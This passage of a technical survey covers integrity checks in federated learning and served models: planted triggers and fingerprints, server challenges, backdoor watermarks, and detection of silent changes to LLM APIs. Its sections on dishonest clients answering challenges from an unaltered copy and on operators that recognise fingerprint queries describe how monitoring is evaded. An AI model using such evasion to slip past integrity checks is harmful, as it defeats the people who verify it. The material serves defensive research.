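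The results for the 10-client and 100-client systems fit this pattern. Each client has more influence on the average when there are fewer clients, and all the high false alarm rates that Carletti and colleagues found for uneven data were in the smaller system. Most of these alarms came from the loss tests. One likely reason is that each client compares the global model with a model it has just trained on its own data, which performs better on those data. Uneven data can't be the whole explanation, because the false alarm rate in one configuration was still 23% when Carletti and colleagues gave ten clients similar data.

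*FedLNS* (2026) describes a related problem in federated language models, where differences between honest updates can hide a malicious one when the updates are compared in full. Its server compares only the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, with a reference built from clients' earlier updates. A client could check the same layers in a new model, but it would miss a change made only to other layers.

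The way the server applies the average can also make honest rounds look strange. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) introduced servers that remember earlier rounds and adjust each weight's step accordingly. In one version, FedAdam, the server keeps two running averages for every weight:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\Delta_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\Delta_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

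Here $\Delta_t$ is the clients' average change, $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how long earlier rounds influence the server's updates. *Client-Centric Federated Adaptive Optimization* (2025) presents this rule alongside plain averaging, in which the step depends only on the current $\Delta_t$. *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (2026) explains the division as rescaling each new update by the typical size of recent ones.

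Suppose the clients' average change has been +0.10 for many rounds, so that $m = 0.10$ and $v = 0.01$. With $\eta = 0.05$, the weight rises by 0.05 per round. In the next round, the clients' changes cancel out, so $\Delta_t$ is zero. With the common values $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the server still raises the weight by about 0.045. A client that had verified the total would know that the average change was zero, but couldn't tell whether the increase came from earlier rounds or from tampering. To check the increase, the client also needs $m$ and $v$ from the previous round, so the parties should include them in the log.

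Rescaling tends to keep step sizes steady even when the clients' updates shrink, which makes it easier to set a threshold for norm checks. But if the agreed schedule raises $\eta$ from 0.05 to 0.12, every honest step becomes 2.4 times as large, the same ratio that Zhu and colleagues reported for one of their altered releases. Zhu and colleagues used plain averaging, as did Carletti and colleagues for models or gradients, so neither study shows how such checks perform with an adaptive server.

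The history may also contain altered models. If the server has added 0.05 in every round, the recorded changes will run from 0.07 to 0.17 instead of from 0.02 to 0.12, and the threshold will rise from 0.13 to 0.18. The false release of 0.65 then passes, because the client's threshold is based on tampered rounds. Class-by-class comparisons have the same weakness. If the older models already contain a backdoor, the error rates may not change when the next model arrives.

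Andreina and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem. They poisoned the model in rounds 100 and 300, before the clients began voting in round 530. With the photograph data, the early backdoors disappeared almost at once because the model was still changing rapidly. With the character data, they faded more slowly. The clients later caught all but one of the new attacks. The result is encouraging for early contamination, but the test didn't cover a mature model or a server that interferes in every round.

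*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) proposes keeping suspicious rounds out of the stored history, so that they can't shift the baseline. In the paper's system, FedMAST, an honest server does this to defend against malicious clients. A client that keeps its own history could follow the same rule, but would have to recognise the first altered round without help. The rule can also prolong false alarms. If a new hospital joins and permanently changes the size of honest updates, a client that excludes every unusual round will never learn the new pattern.

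A safer baseline uses only rounds in which clients verified the aggregation, for example with the tags described earlier. The server can't have added an extra 0.05 in those rounds, although poisoned updates from clients may still have affected them.

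## Test signals planted by clients and challenges set by the server

A client that only compares models can detect only changes that stand out from earlier rounds. It can learn more by planting a recognisable signal in its own update and checking how much of it comes back in the next global model. A server can test its clients by setting them a calculation whose result depends on the exact weights they are using. These active tests check only narrow properties, and a planted signal also ends up in the model that everyone shares.

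### A server that averages only its target

El Mestari and colleagues designed three tests to detect the dishonest server described earlier, which sends its targets a different result from everyone else. A target receives a model built from its own update alone or from the updates of a few chosen clients. In the running example, A and C would receive 0.60, while B, the target, would get back its own 0.40.

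Selective averaging is meant to make the model memorise the target's data. After several rounds, the model fits that data unusually closely, so the server can more easily work out whether it included a particular record. On a dataset of tissue images, this attack had an area under the curve of 0.75 with honest averaging and 0.97 with selective averaging. On handwritten digits, the figure rose from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.70.

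If the server uses plain averaging, B can detect the simplest version by noticing that it received back exactly the model it uploaded. An adaptive server hides this match because earlier rounds also affect the result.

Secure aggregation gives some protection, since the masks cancel only across the full group. A protocol that tolerates dropouts weakens this protection, because the server could pretend that some clients had disconnected. The server still couldn't isolate B if the protocol required two thirds of the clients to remain. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add updates without decrypting them, stops the server from reading the result but doesn't prevent selective averaging.

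### Three signals a client can plant

In the first test, the client gives some of its own training examples false labels. It picks its rarest class, so as to disturb training as little as possible, and relabels a fraction of those examples as the next class on the list. It then trains as usual and uploads the result. Honest updates from other clients should largely correct the false labels. The client measures this with the Poison Effectiveness Score:

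$$\mathrm{PES} = \mathrm{Acc}(M_{\text{local}}, D_{\text{flip}}) - \mathrm{Acc}(M_{\text{agg}}, D_{\text{flip}})$$

Here $D_{\text{flip}}$ is the set of relabelled examples, $M_{\text{local}}$ is the model the client uploaded and $M_{\text{agg}}$ is the model it got back. Accuracy means agreement with the false labels.

Suppose a hospital relabels 20 of the 200 scans in its rarest class. Its own model reproduces 18 of the false labels, and the model the server returns reproduces 3. The score is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, which suggests that other hospitals' updates went into the average. If the server had returned the hospital's own model, the score would be 0. The hospital raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold it sets from honest rounds.

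The second test uses a private trigger, such as a small white patch in the corner of an image. The client trains its model to give every image with the patch a certain label, then measures how often the returned model does the same. A high rate suggests that the server gave this client's update too much weight. The test takes about half as long as the flipped-label test because the client evaluates only the returned model.

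A client can set the threshold by assuming that honest averaging removes the trigger's effect, so that the model gives the chosen label only by chance. With ten classes and 20 test images, the client would raise an alarm if five or more images received the chosen label, which would happen by chance in about 4% of rounds. This assumption is doubtful for small federations. In El Mestari and colleagues' experiments with five clients, the best thresholds were between 70% and 99% of the images, which suggests that much of the trigger's effect survived honest averaging.

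The third test, a weight fingerprint (unrelated to fingerprint queries), marks the weights directly. After training, the client adds a small secret pattern $s$, scaled by a factor $\alpha$, to its update. When the server's update $G$ arrives, the client computes the inner product $\langle G, s\rangle$ by multiplying each weight's change by the matching entry of the pattern and adding up the products. Changes unrelated to the pattern tend to cancel.

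For example, the pattern might consist of 1,000 entries of +1 or −1 at secret positions and zeros elsewhere, and $\alpha$ might be 0.01. If the server returns the client's update alone, the pattern contributes 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 to the result. An honest average of five equally weighted clients reduces this to 2. A client that expects 2 might set its threshold at 4. It would then miss a server that averages three targeted clients, because the pattern would contribute only 3.3.

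### How often the tests were right

El Mestari and colleagues used five image datasets, divided unevenly among the clients. The main experiments with one target had five clients. All three tests raised an alarm within the first two rounds of the attack, but this is weak evidence that they work unless they also raised no alarms in honest rounds.

The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attacks that the test catches):

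$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table gives the F1 score for each test and, in brackets, the false alarm rate implied by the reported precision and recall. The calculation assumes equal numbers of attacked and honest cases, which fits the reported accuracies.

| Dataset | Flipped labels | Private trigger | Weight fingerprint |
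|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.00 (0%) | 0.67 (80%) | 0.80 (50%) |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.68 (96%) | 0.91 (16%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.77 (59%) | 0.67 (93%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| PathMNIST (tissue) | 0.97 (6%) | 0.72 (about 75%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.86 (32%) | 0.72 (70%) | 1.00 (0%) |

A test that raised an alarm every time would score 0.67 on such data, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Several of these results are therefore much weaker than they look. With flipped labels on CIFAR-10, for instance, the client caught every attack but also raised an alarm in 96% of honest cases.

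The choice of threshold explains part of this. With the best threshold for each dataset, the trigger test scored at least 0.94 on every dataset, but a client can't pick that threshold without knowing which rounds were honest. The figures for flipped labels are harder to explain, because a second table in the paper gives scores of at least 0.93 on all five datasets, including a perfect score on CIFAR-10, apparently at the same threshold as the first table.

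The weight fingerprint performed best with one target among five clients. But in another experiment, with 20 clients on MNIST, its F1 score was only about 0.50, regardless of how evenly the data were divided. El Mestari and colleagues suspect that the threshold was poorly calibrated.

Detection became harder when the server averaged three targeted clients out of seven. Even with the best thresholds, flipped labels scored 0.72 to 0.78 on four datasets and 0.94 on CIFAR-10. The trigger scored 0.63 to 0.70, about the same as a detector that always raises an alarm. The weight fingerprint detected the attack only on MNIST, after eight rounds.

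The best threshold for flipped labels also changed, from 0.01 for a single target to between 0.1 and 0.95 for three. In the hospital example, a server that averaged three targets might return a model that reproduced 12 of the 20 false labels. The score would be 0.30, far above the threshold of 0.01, so the hospital would notice nothing. Raising the threshold to 0.50 would catch this attack but cause more false alarms in honest rounds.

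A client with unusual data can also raise a false alarm because no other client's update counteracts its signal. El Mestari and colleagues suggest that clients scale each score by its recent variation. They also argue that a real attack makes the score jump suddenly, but a client would see no jump if the server had attacked from the first round.

### A signal that shows an update was included

A server can also cheat by leaving out a client's contribution. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) uses planted triggers to detect this, so a surviving trigger is a sign that the client was included. The method is meant for institutions such as banks and hospitals that pay an outside company to run the server.

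In each round, one client secretly acts as the verifier. Before training begins, every client receives a secret number that determines its turn, and with ten clients each has a turn every ten rounds. The verifier computes its ordinary gradient and applies it to a copy of the model, which gives a rough forecast of the next global model. On this copy, it computes a second gradient that teaches the model to give a chosen label to images with a certain patch of 2 × 2 pixels. It uploads the ordinary gradient plus $\alpha$ times the trigger gradient $g_{\text{bd}}$. After averaging over $n$ clients, the new global model is

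$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i - \frac{\eta\,\alpha}{n}\, g_{\text{bd}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last term is the planted signal. With ten clients and $\alpha = 10$, the value used in the experiments, the boost exactly offsets the averaging.

The verifier then tests the new model on its own trigger images and accepts the round if the model gives the chosen label for at least 70% of them. In experiments with three image datasets, this share stayed above 70% when the server was honest and fell to about 10% when the server left out the verifier.

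Neural networks quickly forget what later training doesn't reinforce. Qin and colleagues rely on this to remove each trigger before it can interfere with later checks. When they trained a client's model on clean data only, its response to old triggers stayed below the 70% threshold.

A server that omits a client gets away with it if someone else is the verifier. If it drops a random fraction $\rho$ of the clients in each of $k$ rounds, the chance that it drops the verifier at least once is

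$$P = 1-(1-\rho)^k$$

For $\rho = 0.1$, the formula gives 10% after one round, 65% after ten and more than 99.99% after a hundred. Qin and colleagues report the last figure as their detection probability, but it comes from this formula and assumes that the trigger test never fails. A server that always drops the same client would be caught sooner, at that client's next turn. A server that drops one client, and only in the last round, has a 90% chance of escaping.

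The server must not find out which client is the verifier, or it could include that client and drop others. Secure aggregation hides the verifier's boosted update from the server, but the verifier also announces whether it accepts the round. If the server can trace this announcement to a client, it can work out when that client will be the verifier again, because the order of verifiers repeats.

The main advantage of planting a trigger is speed. Qin and colleagues compared their method with LightVeriFL, a cryptographic scheme that checks sums with special hashes. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, planting and checking the trigger took 1.03 seconds per round, 1,877 times faster than LightVeriFL's 1,934 seconds. For the smallest network, the times were 0.39 and 38.6 seconds, a factor of 99. Newer cryptography, such as the tags described earlier, narrows the gap to a few seconds.

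The cryptographic schemes also prove more, because a valid tag shows that the whole total is correct, while a working trigger shows only that the verifier's update strongly influenced the model. If the server includes every update and then adds 0.05 to an unrelated weight, the trigger will probably still work. Extra training after aggregation might erase the trigger and so expose the tampering, but the experiments covered only omitted updates. *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to cryptographic proof. Its clients embed hidden check values in their encrypted updates, which a group of three servers then verifies.

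### A challenge that depends on the exact weights

When the server is trustworthy but the clients may not be, the server can test whether a client is using the model it was sent. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) presents such a test for clients that alter their copy of the model to extract other clients' data.

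In every round, the server uses a secret key to choose 16 examples that no client could have predicted. It computes the gradient of the current global model on these examples and asks each client to do the same with its own copy. A client with different weights will generally get a different gradient. The challenge contains none of the client's own data, so the answer reveals nothing about that data.

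The server and clients round each gradient value to a multiple of 1% of the gradient's average magnitude before computing digests, because computers round numbers differently and comparing exact digests would produce false alarms. If the average is 0.002, the step is 0.00002. A value of 0.0012340 on one machine and 0.0012341 on another both become 62 steps, whereas an altered model might give 0.0013000, or 65 steps. The server and clients then divide the rounded values into blocks of 256 and compute a digest for each block. The server raises an alarm if more than 5% of the digests differ from its own. It allows some mismatches because two machines can still round a value near a boundary to different steps.

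On ordinary processors, honest calculations from four different machines disagreed in at most 3.2% of blocks, while an attack that used the model to generate imitations of other clients' data changed about 89%. GPU results differed from those of ordinary processors in 1.6% to 87% of blocks, so Kuehne-Schlinkert requires clients to answer on an ordinary processor.

"Quantization" in the paper's title refers to this rounding of gradients, not to compressed weights. A client running a compressed copy of the model would compute its gradient from different weights, and the experiments don't show whether the result would stay within 5%. The server could probably avoid the problem by computing its own answer from the same compressed copy. Kuehne-Schlinkert discusses systems that compress gradients before sending them, where the server applies the same compression to its reference. Honest answers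 should still match in these systems, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

In the main experiments, five clients trained a photograph classifier, and one or two of them attacked it using one of two methods. The gradient check caught all 48 attacking clients and raised no false alarms. Detection remained perfect with 50 clients, 40% of them malicious, because the server compares each answer with its own, never with other clients' answers. For a model with 26 million parameters, the server needed 32 milliseconds per round. It requested digests for only 256 randomly chosen blocks, which reduced each answer from 1.74 MB to 4.35 KB.

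A dishonest client can defeat the challenge by keeping two copies of the model. When attackers altered one copy and answered from the other, their answers were identical to those of honest clients, and the server caught none of them. The same trick works against a client's self-reported file digest. The challenge can't prove that the copy that answered is the copy in use, but it can find a device that loaded the wrong version or has corrupted weights in memory, provided the error changes enough blocks.

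Kuehne-Schlinkert also tried to catch clients that leave the model intact but spend extra time analysing it. Comparing response times across clients worked under quiet conditions, but it flagged half of the honest clients when simulated network delays varied by about 200 milliseconds. Comparing each client with its own past caused fewer false alarms but missed the attacking client, because the attacker's past response times already included the extra work.

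### What planted signals do to the shared model

The server's challenge leaves the model unchanged, but the false labels and triggers that clients plant become part of its training. El Mestari and colleagues measured the effect on tissue images with 20 clients. One testing client made no visible difference. When ten clients each flipped the labels on 35% of their rarest class, accuracy stayed about two percentage points lower. A loss of this size is plausible, because half the clients relabelled about a third of one of the nine classes, which is at most 1.9% of all labels. When they flipped 10%, the loss was negligible. Weight fingerprints caused only temporary dips in accuracy.

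Defences against poisoning may treat a testing client as an attacker. A trimmed mean can discard the values that carry the signal, and Krum can exclude the client's entire update. Qin and colleagues make their boosted triggers especially conspicuous by multiplying the trigger gradient by ten and using a learning rate for it that is 50 to 200 times the normal one. If the agreed rules limit the size of updates, the testing client may have to break them to send a detectable signal.

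Signals from different clients can also interfere with one another. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, trained an image classifier to respond to one trigger and then taught it a second trigger with a different target label. The first trigger became much less effective, and the drop was larger than after ordinary training. Earlier work had found that triggers with the same target label tend to coexist.

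Both effects could mislead clients that plant triggers at the same time, although Li and colleagues planted theirs one after the other. If one client's trigger suppresses another's, a client looking for selective averaging may miss an attack, and one checking whether it was included may wrongly conclude that the server dropped it. If many clients share a trigger and a label, the signal will survive an honest average and look like selective averaging. Qin and colleagues avoid these collisions by allowing only one verifier per round, so the other clients learn nothing directly from that round.

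Li and colleagues use this interference to test clients. Before each round, the server trains its own trigger, called a watermark, into the global model using unrelated images, such as handwritten characters if the model classifies photographs. Ordinary training mostly preserves the watermark, but a client that plants a backdoor tends to erase it. The server excludes any client whose model responds to fewer than 5% of the watermarked images. With one attacker and unevenly divided data, the test caught more than 95% of malicious updates and wrongly excluded fewer than 10.5% of honest ones.

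The server's watermark test conflicts with the clients' own tests. A hospital that plants a trigger to check on the server may erase the watermark and be excluded as an attacker. The watermark also changes the model, so clients no longer receive the plain average of their updates. Clients that verify the average will find a discrepancy every round unless the specification permits the watermark and the log records how the server added it. Even then, they need a way to check that the server added nothing else.

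Planted triggers matter most in the final release because no later training round will remove them. In Qin and colleagues' scheme, the last global model still contains a working backdoor known to one client, so each institution trains its copy on clean data before using it and does not share the retrained model. This restored accuracy to about the level of ordinary federated training. The institutions' models then differ, as with any personalisation, so they need to keep the last shared model as a common reference.

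## Querying a served model to see whether it has changed

A hospital that uses a finished model through an online service cannot inspect the model's weights or plant a signal during training. It can still record the model's answers to a set of inputs while it has reason to trust the model, then send the same inputs later and compare the answers. An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input, so even one difference suggests that the model or the software around it has changed. Language models are designed to vary their answers, so detecting a change requires a statistical test.

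### How many queries it takes

Say an alteration changes the model's answer for a share $p$ of inputs. The answers to $n$ randomly chosen inputs all stay the same with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one changed answer has the same form as for the random block checks described earlier:

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, measured $p$ for nine image classifiers, one for each combination of three network types and three datasets. They made 30 altered versions of each classifier, five for each of six kinds of alteration. On average, an altered version labelled 7.095% of ordinary images differently from the original. At that rate, 41 queries give a 95% chance of at least one changed answer.

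The rates for different kinds of alteration vary widely around the average. The table lists the rate Hoque and colleagues measured for each kind and the number of queries the formula gives.

| Alteration | Ordinary answers changed | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.24% | 1,247 |
| Changing the label of one chosen image | 0.86% | 347 |
| Flipping up to five bits | 2.33% | 128 |
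| Training in a backdoor | 6.44% | 46 |
| Removing the smallest weights | 11.61% | 25 |
| Rounding weights to between 4 and 8 bits | 21.09% | 13 |

A verifier who stops at 41 queries has a 9% chance of noticing the fine-tuned last layer. If all six kinds of alteration were equally likely and each changed answers at its average rate, 41 queries would detect about 66% of them, not 95%.

If $n$ random inputs produce no changed answers, the verifier can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$, because $(1-p)^n$ falls to 0.05 when $p$ is roughly $3/n$. For example, 300 unchanged answers give 95% confidence that the alteration affects at most about 1% of inputs. This bound applies only to inputs like those in the test, not to inputs that contain a backdoor's trigger.

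An operator can also hide an alteration by using the altered model for only some requests. If the altered model handles one request in ten, the average change rate falls from 7.1% to 0.7%, and the verifier needs 421 queries instead of 41.

### Queries close to a decision boundary

Most ordinary images make poor test inputs because the model classifies them with high confidence, so a small change to the model leaves its top prediction the same. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced SSF, a method that looks for inputs on which small changes to the weights have the largest effect, so that their labels change easily. It reported that using these inputs can reduce the number of queries by a factor of up to 1,000.

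Several later methods look instead for a decision boundary, where the model is undecided between two or more classes. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) presents one called IBSF. For example, a tumour detector might rate a scan as 90% healthy, 7% benign and 3% malignant. An alteration to the model that moves each figure by up to two points leaves the label unchanged. But if the model's owner first adjusts the scan's pixels slightly, until the ratings are 34%, 33% and 33%, the same alteration can easily put a different class first.

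To find such adjustments, IBSF maximises the entropy of a chosen set $C$ of $K$ classes:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{i \in C} y_i \log y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $i$. In the example, $H$ rises from 0.39 for the original scan to 1.10 for the adjusted one, which is practically the maximum for three classes. The owner needs the weights to make a query and proceeds as follows:

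1. Start with a normal image and select the $K$ classes that the model considers most likely.
2. Calculate how each pixel affects $H$, then move all the pixels a small step in the direction that increases it.
3. If the total change exceeds a set limit, scale it back so that the image still looks like the original.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, then store the image with the label that the unaltered model gives it.

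The verifier later sends a few of these images to the service and raises an alarm if any label differs from the stored one. This requires only the service's top label for each image, not its probabilities.

Bai and colleagues argue that queries become more sensitive as $K$ increases, because the entropy at a point where $K$ classes tie is $\log K$. Their proof assumes that an alteration is equally likely to shift the boundary in any direction, which makes their measure of sensitivity depend only on the original model's output. The measure therefore can't predict how often labels will change. A simpler way to estimate this is to suppose that $K$ classes tie exactly and that an alteration is equally likely to favour any of them. The original label then stays the same with probability $1/K$, so it changes half the time with two classes and 90% of the time with ten.

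The experiments show the same trend at lower rates, as expected if the queries lie near the boundary but not exactly on it. The hardest attack to detect on a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs changes the label of a single image. One query detected this attack in 35.7% of tests with $K=2$ and 65.2% with $K=10$. With five queries and a large enough $K$, IBSF detected every alteration on all three datasets. When Bai and colleagues gave an attacker 1,000 fingerprint queries, the attacker could train an altered model to give the original labels for all of them, but detection with fresh queries fell by only about 10%.

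Harmless changes may also alter the labels of such sensitive queries. An honest operator might move the model to a processor that rounds slightly differently, which could change the label when two are nearly tied. The owner can reduce this risk by running each query on several kinds of machine beforehand and discarding any that get different labels. Compression is a bigger problem. In Hoque and colleagues' experiments, rounding the weights changed the labels of 61% of IBSF queries. If the agreed process includes compression, the owner must prepare the queries from the compressed release, or an honest service will fail the check.

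*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check a model without its weights. It uses a generative model that encodes an image as a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. The method varies the numbers until the image's label changes, and keeps images close to that point. A trusted third party then gives each user about seven of these images as queries, which the user sends only once so that the operator can't learn them. In the paper's own tests, the method detected every alteration with fewer than ten queries. Bai and colleagues warn that, without the weights, the check will confirm an altered model if someone had already altered it before it generated the reference labels.

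*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for steep boundaries, where the model's scores change especially quickly, and spreads the queries over different parts of the boundary. MiSentry, presented in *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024), builds a collection of altered models and searches for inputs on which they disagree with the original, rather than for boundaries. To make the queries harder to recognise, it also keeps the model's uncertainty about each one within the range for normal images.

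### Allowing for random answers

A language model usually draws each token, a word or part of a word, at random from a list of likely candidates, so an unaltered model can give different answers to the same question. In *ESF*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025) allow for this by having the owner record the 50 most likely first tokens for each query. The verifier raises an alarm if the service returns any other first token. The owner searches for queries that produce unusually large values just before the model's last layer. Bai and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, this makes the output more sensitive to changes in the weights.

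Bai and colleagues tested five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters against fine-tuning, backdoors and compression. A single query detected between 43.4% and 100% of altered models, depending on the model and the alteration, and five queries detected at least 99.2%. There were no false alarms when the service chose from at most 50 candidate tokens. When it chose from 100, they report a false alarm rate of 11.2% with one query and 2.8% with five. The second figure doesn't fit their rule that one unexpected token triggers an alarm, because under that rule extra queries can only add false alarms. If each query independently had an 11.2% chance of a false alarm, five queries would raise at least one 45% of the time.

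The most sensitive queries also look nothing like ordinary text. When Bai and colleagues constrained the queries to stay closer to normal sentences, the detection rate in one test was 27.6% with one query and 93.4% with five.

A more common innocent change is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, separate this from tampering by using the fact that temperature can change the original probabilities $p_i$ only in a particular way:

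$$q_i(\beta) = \frac{p_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,\beta}}$$

Suppose the original model answers a query with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. Halving the temperature ($\beta = 2$) changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%. No temperature setting makes "Sure" more common than "Yes", so if the service returns "Sure" 60% of the time, something else has changed. The verifier repeats the query and raises an alarm if the frequencies fit no value of $\beta$, or if a token from outside the recorded list appears too early. The user chooses the overall false alarm rate in advance. With five queries, the method detected up to 98.8% of models that had been only slightly fine-tuned.

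### Monitoring live services

Outside users rarely have the weights of a commercial model, but they can compare its current replies with earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even if the model stays the same, partly because the server processes each request together with other people's. The verifier therefore collects several replies in each of two periods, say ten, averages each token's log probability within each period, and calculates the mean difference between the periods. The verifier then repeatedly shuffles the 20 replies into two random groups and compares those groups in the same way. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the real ones, the service has probably changed.

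In tests on open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, versus $146 for an earlier test that compares whole responses. The researchers monitored 189 services for four months and found 37 likely changes. The main limitation is that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned the necessary probabilities.

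Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes using only the text of the model's answers. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, and look for inputs on which the top two tokens have almost the same score. On these inputs, tiny rounding differences determine which token the model chooses, so the answer varies between requests. After even a slight change to the weights, the model tends to choose the same token every time. The verifier can find these inputs without knowing anything about the model, by sending random one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that receive different answers.

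For each check, the verifier sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the answers with 50 earlier ones per prompt. A single prompt would be unreliable, because an unchanged model that chooses between two tokens with equal probability gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. This happens by chance on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. On open models with known alterations, the method had an area under the curve of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67.

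The researchers then monitored 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed that one of these occurred when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. The other seven may be model changes, new hardware or edited system prompts, and the test can't distinguish between these or show whether the provider was entitled to make them.

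Someone who has the weights of the advertised model can test whether a service is using it, even without earlier answers from the service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each response from the service among responses from a local copy. If the service is running the same model, every rank should be equally likely. An honest provider can still fail such a test if it uses a different temperature, penalises repeated words or adds default instructions.

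*API-TAIL* (2026) allows for these differences. The verifier uses the local copy to calculate how surprising each response is, then finds the temperature at which the whole batch looks most typical. This largely cancels out settings that affect every response. Responses from a cheaper substitute model tend to remain unusual, so the verifier counts responses that are more than three standard deviations more surprising than the local model's typical output. It sets the threshold by simulating honest services with 16 to 19 configurations and using the one that produces the most unusual responses.

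With 200 requests, the test had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 real services that appeared honest. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a service that used the substitute for 10% of requests. In one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model, it detected nothing even with 400 requests. When the researchers made the same allowance for differences found in honest services, the rank-based test and the earlier test of whole responses detected no substitution at the 10% rate. Tests with high detection rates against a single reference configuration may therefore perform worse on real services.

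### Operators that recognise the test

Fingerprint queries reveal an alteration only if the altered model answers them. A dishonest operator can use the original model to answer requests that look like tests and the altered one to answer all others, much as the clients used two copies of the model to defeat the server's challenge. Hoque and colleagues proved that the same property that makes fingerprint queries useful also helps the operator identify them.

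Let $s(x)$ be the probability that an alteration, drawn at random from some collection, changes the answer to input $x$. Let $F$ be the distribution of fingerprint queries and $G$ that of ordinary inputs. The extra sensitivity of fingerprint queries is the difference between the averages, $\Delta = \mathbb{E}_F[s]-\mathbb{E}_G[s]$. The proof takes two lines:

$$|\Delta| = \left|\mathbb{E}_F[s]-\mathbb{E}_G[s]\right| \le \mathrm{TV}(F,G) \quad \text{because } 0 \le s(x) \le 1$$

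$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(F,G)}{2} \ge \frac{1+|\Delta|}{2}$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $F$ and $G$ give to any set of inputs. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't differ between $F$ and $G$ by more than TV. BA is the operator's best possible balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fingerprint queries and the share of ordinary inputs classified correctly. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. If fingerprint queries were indistinguishable from ordinary inputs, $\Delta$ would have to be zero, and fingerprint queries would be no more sensitive than ordinary inputs.

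The theorem guarantees only a minimum balanced accuracy, which averages 52.9% for SSF and 71.1% for SDBF over the nine models. Operators who know the method can do far better in practice. Hoque and colleagues' classifiers recognised 96% to 100% of the queries from each of the five methods, while wrongly flagging at most 4.8% of ordinary images. SSF has the smallest extra sensitivity, yet its queries were among the easiest to recognise. Much of the problem therefore comes from how current methods create queries.

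The table shows what happens when the operator uses the original model to answer every recognised query. The last column gives the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of at least ten changed answers.

| Queries | Answers changed, no filtering | Answers changed, with filtering | Queries needed with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | at most 0.0022% | at least 708,000 |
| SSF | 13.0% | 0.0104% | 151,400 |
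| IBSF | 45.8% | 0.0163% | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 7.0% | 221 |

Ordinary images are the most effective queries when the operator filters queries, even though they are the least sensitive without filtering. The operator can't avoid detection by answering them from the original model, because it would then be serving the original model to its users. Requiring ten changed answers is demanding when a classifier normally gives the same input the same label, but the comparison looks similar if only one is required. A 95% chance of at least one changed answer takes 493 MiSentry queries or 42 ordinary images.

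Fingerprint queries kept their advantage over ordinary images when the operator was looking for a different kind of fingerprint query. A classifier trained to recognise MiSentry queries caught only a quarter of those from PublicCheck, and the verifier needed 66 queries to get ten changed answers, about a third as many as with ordinary images. This was the most favourable combination for the verifier. Operators that knew several methods were better at recognising queries from one they had not seen examples from, catching on average 54% of PublicCheck queries and 66% of MiSentry queries.

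Hoque and colleagues also tried to make queries harder to recognise. Their method, MAZE, reduced the recognition rate to 60%, but only 7.19% of the queries it successfully created changed labels, hardly more than the rate for ordinary images. A verifier would need 216 of these queries to get ten changed answers, even if none were filtered out.

Their conclusions apply to five methods for image classifiers that return only a label, and to the six kinds of alteration they tested. Better methods may exist. Real operators could also do better than the experiments suggest, because the classifiers did not use the time of each query or the account that sent it.

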